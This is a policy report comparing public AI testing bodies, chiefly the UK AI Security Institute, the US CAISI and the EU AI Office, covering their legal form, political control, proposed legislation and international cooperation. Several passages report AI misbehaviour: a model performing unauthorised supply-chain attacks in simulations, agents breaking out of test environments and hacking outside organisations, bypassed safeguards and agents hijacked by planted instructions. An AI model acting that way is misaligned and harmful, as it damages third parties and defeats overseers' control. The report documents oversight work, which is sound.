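In February 2025 ministers used their control over AISI to change what it would study. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and would also work with the defence ministry's scientists and the national cyber security agency.

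In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models" from any country, whether open or closed. He had also launched the criminal misuse team himself. Unlike the board of an independent institute, AISI had no formal way to refuse such instructions.

It is less clear how much the instructions changed. Kyle told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Hogarth said in the original announcement that the focus "from the start has been on security". But eWeek pointed out that the institute's stated goal in 2023 had been to explore all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control. Beaumont, who became director after the change, wrote in December 2025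 that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

The publications mostly support Kyle and Hogarth. AISI's first test results, published in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability of models to act on their own, but not bias. Bias was in the founding plans but did not become a large part of the published work.

AISI continued to research other social effects after its name changed. In 2025 it studied whether chatbots misinform voters, and it published experiments in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people. It also kept studying how models might escape human control, a risk Kyle mentioned in his letter. The episode shows that a minister can redirect AISI, but it was a mild test, since Kyle mainly told it to avoid a subject it had published little about. AISI's legal form would not have protected a more important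 line of research.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticises large technology companies, objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence. But she feared that superficial checks, done in the name of security, would clear these systems for military use before they were ready. She argued that proper evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

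The government's announcement gave Khlaaf some grounds for concern. It also introduced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the minister was seeking Anthropic's help with economic growth while his institute tested Anthropic's models. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, which offers some protection, but less separation than Khlaaf wanted.

Hogarth's remark about security does not answer her objection, since he made it earlier, in the announcement, and it concerned AISI's subject matter rather than its independence. A better answer is AISI's policy of not certifying any model as safe. This makes it less likely that an unsafe model will get official clearance, although a company can still tell customers that the British government has tested its product.

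### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and announced on his first day that he would break up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, AISI, AI strategy and public-sector use of AI went to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to the business department, and digital services to the culture department. A British prime minister decides how to divide work among departments, and AISI had no legal duties of its own to transfer. ARIA also lost its parent department, but it keeps its own board and contracts no matter which ministry oversees it.

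AISI's exact place at the centre of government took longer to become clear. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that a minister told the Lords it would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office has since announced Leung's new posts and published the AI minister's speech about AISI's work. AISI's website is unreliable on this point, since its home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT in October and its page footers still placed it there at the end of November.

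The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister. The new office includes an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, AISI's former director, would lead it. This should make it easier for AISI's warnings to reach the top of government. It also puts AISI alongside officials whose job is to promote AI for growth, though that was already true in DSIT.

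The Institute for Government thought the reorganisation was a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department had brought related subjects together and had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up in 2023. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. The new AI minister would have to work across two departments, neither of which ran the government's digital service. Putting AI at the centre would not necessarily speed up its use in public services, since the digital service had struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office. She wanted Burnham to make clear who was responsible for what now that the department had been broken up.

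Most of this criticism concerns digital government and the adoption of AI, which depend on cooperation between departments. AISI is a fairly self-contained team of researchers, so it may have had less to lose from the breakup. But the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the Lords that an organisation of this kind would take 12 months to settle, long enough for three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum. In early August Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*).

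AISI's published output did not visibly slow after the move. In late September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it published several more studies in October. Publications are an imperfect measure, because some of that work must have begun before the move, and delays in hiring or a loss of experienced staff would take longer to show. The most obvious disruption of the autumn was the 17 days AISI spent without early access to new American models. That followed a request from the White House and would have affected AISI in any department.

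## How is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up?

CAISI is a small testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department created it, and no act of Congress sets out its duties. It has kept testing models under two presidents and three names. In 2026, however, the Trump administration removed its director, stopped its public reports and seems to have given its tests little weight in decisions about the release of frontier models.

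### Why the Commerce Department put it in NIST

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The order gave NIST new work on testing and guidelines, but the Commerce Department created the institute, so it could continue when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

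NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so companies may adopt or ignore its guidelines. It has also tested commercial face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers volunteer their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers have not seen. In 2019 it reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces far more often than white ones. NIST could not order anyone to fix this, but buyers could see which products had the problem.

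Companies also had less to fear from NIST than from a regulator, which might use what it learned to penalise them. They already knew NIST, which had consulted industry at length before publishing a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, told a hearing in early 2026 that CAISI's evaluations were essential to a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. On this view, another advantage is that NIST works out how to test a model, while the agencies that already oversee medicine or aviation decide what to require.

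In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved for encryption. NIST withdrew it the next year, but many cryptographers became warier of NIST's standards. CAISI could lose trust in the same way if companies came to see its tests as a tool of whoever held power in Washington.

### The consortium

In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, along with universities, civil-society groups and some state and local governments. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contributes expertise, data or software to working groups on subjects such as red-teaming and labelling AI-generated content.

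The consortium has no authority over its members or over CAISI. It gives CAISI, a small office, access to far more specialists than it could employ, and gives members an early say in guidelines that their customers may later expect them to follow. Large companies can spare more staff to take part than charities can, so they probably have more influence.

The consortium continued under different terms after the change of president. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a revised agreement asking them to help reduce "ideological bias" and no longer mentioning "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The consortium is now called the NIST AI Consortium. A software trade association still describes itself as a proud member in Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements for a Senate bill.

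### A new name and more tasks

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss as many as 500 recent hires, which could have emptied the institute, then little more than a year old. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research, according to the announcement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Biden had already given the institute almost the same role in a national security memorandum he signed in October 2024. MacKenzie's organisation,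 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

The White House then expanded CAISI's work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, look for security weaknesses in foreign models, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That autumn CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

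The latest name change, part of the president's campaign against the term "AI", had even less to do with CAISI's work. In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

### Dismantled or merely sidelined?

Most of the evidence about the institute's technical work suggests that it survived under a new name, as some say, though some critics say it was dismantled. Its research agreement with Scale AI dates from February 2025, before the first change of name, and FedScoop reported the agreement's first product, the DualChem chemistry test, in October 2026, after the second. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, cited two people familiar with CAISI who said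 it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety.

CAISI's standing suffered more in 2026 than in the year it was first renamed. In April, according to Transformer, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, details of CAISI's testing agreements with three developers. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

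Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). It had not done so by early November. The acting director, Arvind Raman, was Purdue University's dean of engineering before he became head of NIST, which announced his confirmation to that post in July (NIST, 2026).

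Transformer also reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because AISI has more than three times the staff, companies choose what to put in such documents, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. But it does leave outsiders with little evidence for judging CAISI.

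"Dismantled" is therefore wrong, and "survived" leaves out too much. Transformer's own word, "sidelined", is the most accurate.

### CAISI's part in the model restrictions of summer 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to a frantic 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it.

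CAISI played only a minor part. According to Transformer, Fall was briefed on the models' capabilities, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before the shutdown. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Bessent and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played a minor part when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

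The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, issued the order under its powers over exports, though it is legally unsettled whether those powers cover foreigners using a model on American servers. The department had both the authority to restrict a model and a team able to examine it, but no established procedure linking the two. CAISI was well suited to checking Amazon's claim. Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had done so, and he blamed the lack of a trusted, standard process more than the personal hostility between officials and Anthropic.

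The White House soon became more directly involved. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed a CNBC report in July that companies now needed government approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle, to use certain advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

### Rivals inside the government

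Several other offices are now involved in CAISI's area of work. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity, became involved because frontier models are increasingly good at hacking. Its head, Sean Cairncross, took part in the discussions about Mythos. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, run by Michael Kratsios, coordinates science policy across the government. In October 2026 Trump also made the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar".

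In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly, according to a Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised an article in The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

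Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the industry. ABC News also reported that others thought the move could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support the second group, because CAISI had relevant expertise but little influence on the result. But moving three leaders out of a small office weakens it and gives developers reason to doubt that they are dealing with a neutral measurement agency. That neutrality was much of the reason for choosing NIST. Kratsios also has a narrower idea of CAISI's purpose than its recent work suggests. At the hearing with Obernolte, he said standards were "the focus that they should have".

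*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST, which houses CAISI, was starting a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models' performance in selected areas using its own data.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how the work is now divided. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the administration had still not released the text a month later. Reuters says only that CAISI "plays a role" in the framework.

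### Three bills to put it into law

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is the narrowest of the three bills and has made the most progress this session. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, bringing back the initials CAISI with a new meaning.

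The centre would test American models under voluntary agreements, assess foreign ones, study defences against attacks such as tampering and jailbreaks, and help NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards. The bill denies the director any power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. No level of government could use information that a company shared with the centre to regulate the company's related activities. This protection should encourage companies to share information, but it might also stop officials from acting on a danger that a company had disclosed.

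Some of the recent trouble could recur under this bill. The commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, would appoint the director, with no Senate vote, fixed term or protection against dismissal. The director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, and a secretary who disliked a report could replace the director. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a version of the bill from a week earlier, required the director to publish standards and guidelines, but the substitute dropped that duty.

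The most useful protection may be to require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and to let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026 this might have brought CAISI's test results into the discussion earlier, though it would not have helped with private calls between business leaders and cabinet members.

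The bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary, who now controls CAISI, to study moving it out of NIST. The text says the secretary "may" conduct the study, although Transformer reported that the bill "calls for" one. The study would consider whether to make the centre a separate agency of the Commerce Department or transfer it to an existing one, and whether it needs more authority or money. It would cover only moves within Commerce, although some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, Defense or State because Commerce's role in promoting business can conflict with ensuring safety.

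The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is far more ambitious. Obernolte wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and it lists 27 duties for the centre, from detecting synthetic content to helping identify occupations that need AI training. The most important is to license private auditors, who would check whether frontier developers were following the act and managing catastrophic risks adequately. The draft would make CAISI a regulator of these auditors, with the power to revoke their licences. CAISI still could not penalise a developer itself, but it could refer the case to the attorney general, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also receive reports of serious safety incidents.

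| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the centre would be | NIST | The Commerce Department, but not necessarily NIST |
| Who would appoint the director | The commerce secretary, through an under secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Main powers | None to regulate | Licensing auditors, charging fees and referring cases for enforcement |
| Technical experts hired under special pay rules | No more than 15 | No limit |
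| When it would expire | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Proposed funding | $20 million a year | $100 million a year |

Both texts have an expiry date, so Congress would have to renew CAISI's legal basis or let it lapse.

The third bill is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced in February 2026. According to endorsements published by Young's office, it would authorise CAISI within NIST, support a consortium on good practice, create testing facilities with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, and strengthen cooperation with allies. It makes CAISI one part of a research programme, whereas the Great American AI Act puts it at the centre of a system of oversight. An earlier version, which would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, passed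 the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but never reached a full Senate vote.

### What the midterms change

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 does not appear to have advanced since the committee vote. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft for discussion and had not introduced it by July. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, explained that the draft would override many state AI laws for three years. Transformer judged that this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In September, St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon.

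Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Until then, lawmakers could attach a small bill such as H.R. 9363 to a larger one. The 2020 AI research law that both House texts would amend passed this way, as part of the annual defence bill.

They will do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both houses in November. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it, so she has a good chance of reviving her bill with Young. But she may now want more. In October she published her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats will also be freer to drop the override of state laws, which many of them opposed.

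They will still need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and then Trump's signature. A law that only confirms CAISI's existing role should be the easiest to pass. The science committee's vote was unanimous, and Kratsios has called putting CAISI into law an "important part of the larger AI agenda". The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, so it would be less willing to accept a power to license auditors.

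Since August, members of Congress have been asking why CAISI's public reports stopped. From January, committee chairs in the new Democratic majority will be able to demand documents and testimony about this without waiting for a law.

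## How have other countries and the European Union built theirs?

Most other governments attached their AI safety institutes to existing organisations, such as research laboratories or universities. The European Union put its testers inside a regulator, the AI Office, which can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

| Body | Form | Host or lead | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulator | European Commission | Early 2024 |
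| Japan AI Safety Institute | Office in a public technology body | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government office with outside research programmes | Federal industry department | November 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Office in a public research institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
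| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Hub with partner institutions | Electronics and IT ministry | January 2025 |
| INESIA (France) | Network of public bodies | Defence and security secretariat, with the industry directorate | January 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities, laboratories and think tanks | None | February 2025 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Unit in a department | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025 |

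### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. The Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Two years later it had just passed that number. More than 40 of those staff worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has about 200 staff, although it has no enforcement role.

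The office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. These duties began in August 2025. The office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before the duties began comply.

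The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the office called "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice for settling questions, and expected them to continue after the formal powers took effect.

If talking fails, the Commission can demand documents and information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called this power the foundation of the whole system, because the office cannot judge whether a company is complying without knowing what its models can do and how it trained them. The office used the power quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August and putting extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

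The next step is to test the model. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, allows this when documents are not enough to show whether a company is complying, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then require access to the model, including its source code, by a set date.

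*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies how extensive that access can be. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, which helps keep the test questions secret. An institute that depends on voluntary access can only request the same terms.

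The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Christoph warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The rule could shrink that pool further, since people with the right skills are likely to have worked for AI developers.

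After evaluating a model, the European Commission can request changes under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches the act, gives misleading answers, refuses access or fails to carry out a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

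### Does the power reach unreleased models?

AISI and CAISI try to test models before release, when a developer can still fix a problem easily. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's right to demand access may begin only once the public can use the model. The July regulation seems to give the Commission somewhat more reach, because in an emergency it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a first finding that a company has probably broken the act. No court has yet decided where the exemption ends.

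The first important case may depend on this point. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

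Both breaches happened during testing, and legal experts doubted that the act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the Commission loses that argument, the EU will have only weak powers over laboratories, despite its strong powers over products.

Staffing is another limit. In an open letter described by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. One of the groups, Pour Demain, had earlier recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now.

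### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the EU's AI Act, postponed many duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in hiring, but did not change the powers to evaluate models, request measures and fine model providers.

It also gave the AI Office more to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the office alone now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which would include a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines as well. If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the law, it can ask the office to look into it, and the office must answer within four months.

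The office is also responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, although accredited private or public testers will do the work and the companies will pay for it.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. The European Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the panel. Yoshua Bengio, who has also advised AISI, is a member.

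The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of AI providers may serve, and the panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI.

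The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. A majority of members, at least 31 if all seats are filled, must support it. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request measures, or close the alert without acting.

The member leading a piece of work can also ask the office to obtain information from a company, if a third of the panel supports the request. The office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may see the answers, so the other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without seeing some of the evidence for it.

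The panel is better protected from companies than from the Commission, which appoints and can dismiss its members and helps run its secretariat. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, a post the European Commission describes in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Still, the panel must publish its opinions unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests", and members can start work on an alert without being asked. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

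### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea each put their institute inside a public technical body that already had laboratories or engineers, much as the United States did with NIST.

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also works on cybersecurity and runs national computing exams. The agency comes under the economy ministry, but about ten ministries have a say in the institute's work. The institute has mainly produced guidance, including two guides published in September 2024, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and the other on red-teaming. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government decided to expand it. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, so no regulator enforces the institute's guidance.

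South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory, and aimed for about 30 staff in its first year. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has a basis in legislation. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it, so the act does not guarantee that the institute will survive.

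The same act requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks. The science ministry enforces this, while the institute does research and testing. South Korea has put testing and enforcement in separate organisations under one minister, whereas the EU has combined them.

### Singapore and Canada

Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The government had funded the centre since 2022 to study privacy and trustworthy technology. The institute's researchers are university employees, and regulation remains with government agencies. Singapore has nevertheless helped to lead the international network's joint tests, and the institute's website hosts the best-practice document that the network issued in July 2026.

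Canada divided the work of its AI Safety Institute among three organisations. A small office in the federal industry department runs the institute and represents it abroad. CIFAR, a research charity that has supported Canadian work on AI for decades, runs a programme in which academics propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, handles projects that the government chooses.

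This gives Canada's academics more freedom than AISI's staff have, since a minister who wanted to redirect the academics' research would have to change the terms of CIFAR's funding. However, the arrangement includes no close equivalent of AISI's large in-house testing team. A programme of academic grants works well for developing new methods but is poorly suited to examining an unreleased model in two weeks.

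### France, India and China

France announced INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, on 31 January 2025. INESIA has no legal existence of its own and coordinates four public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer-science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's industry directorate. The secretariat's role gives INESIA a closer link to national security than most networks have.

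India's institute has a hub in the government's IndiaAI Mission that sets priorities and pays universities and other partners to do the research. Early projects included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, subjects that Britain has moved away from. India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026 but is not a member of the international network of these institutes.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to AISI and similar institutes. It can arrange talks and joint research, but it does not speak for the government and cannot commit it to anything. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a private consultancy that works on AI safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications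 Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, is also a member.

China's foreign ministry states the country's official positions on AI in diplomacy, and the Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain generative AI services to the public. Britain and the United States have no such compulsory checks before release, but political content is a large part of what Chinese officials look for.

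The work of the association's members is most useful to foreign officials as a guide to what Chinese specialists are worried about and what Chinese officials may be willing to hear. The association's statements are not policy, but they still deserve attention because several members depend on state money and the association could hardly claim to represent Chinese expertise abroad if the government objected.

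### Australia's late start

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, to begin work early in 2026. Its form is the closest to Britain's, as it is a unit inside a government department with no powers of its own. It advises existing regulators and tests models.

Australia had already taken part in international tests for a year without an institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the department drew on outside researchers, including some at the national science agency, CSIRO. A country can evidently contribute this way, but it then has to assemble a team for each project.

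### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network has no legal powers and no staff of its own. Its most concrete achievement has been three joint tests.

- The first, in November 2024, was a pilot in which several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Small differences in how each team set up a test changed the scores.
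- The second, in February 2025, compared two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Using another AI model to grade the answers was convenient, but its judgements did not always match those of human reviewers.
- The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the subjects were leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants were mainly trying to learn how to test agents, and did not set out to rank the models.

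If two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, a government should be wary of acting on one institute's score alone. The language results also give smaller countries a reason to take part, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer barely tested.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is missing from the published lists of participants in the second and third tests. The UK AI Security Institute names representatives of the other nine members in its account of the third test.

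In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain, as UKTN reported in *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done, and also "institutes", which had never accurately described the EU's regulator. The new name describes what the joint tests had mostly been about, and probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

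The Americans did become more active. CAISI hosted members in San Diego that same month to discuss automated evaluations. NIST said in February 2026 that the resulting consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The discussions led to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a voluntary guide to best practice that starts with deciding what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable tests. All ten members were still in the network when the UK AI Security Institute (2026) announced the guide.

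### Can the members share confidential results?

The joint tests largely avoided this problem by using public benchmarks and, in the first two, open-weight models. Findings from an unreleased model, or from a test that shows how to make a weapon, are harder to share.

Two national institutes can test a model together if its developer agrees. In late 2024, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Conditions were unusually good because both institutes were government offices, both companies had consented, and the two countries had exchanged secret intelligence for some 80 years.

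The EU is the most difficult partner for sharing confidential information. EU law requires the Commission's staff and outside experts to keep companies' secrets, and the July 2026 regulation generally forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains for a case that could lead to a fine. But the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Most of the network's other members are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they would qualify.

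If AISI passed a troubling result to the EU's AI Office, the developer could face an investigation. A cautious developer would therefore forbid such sharing in its access agreement.

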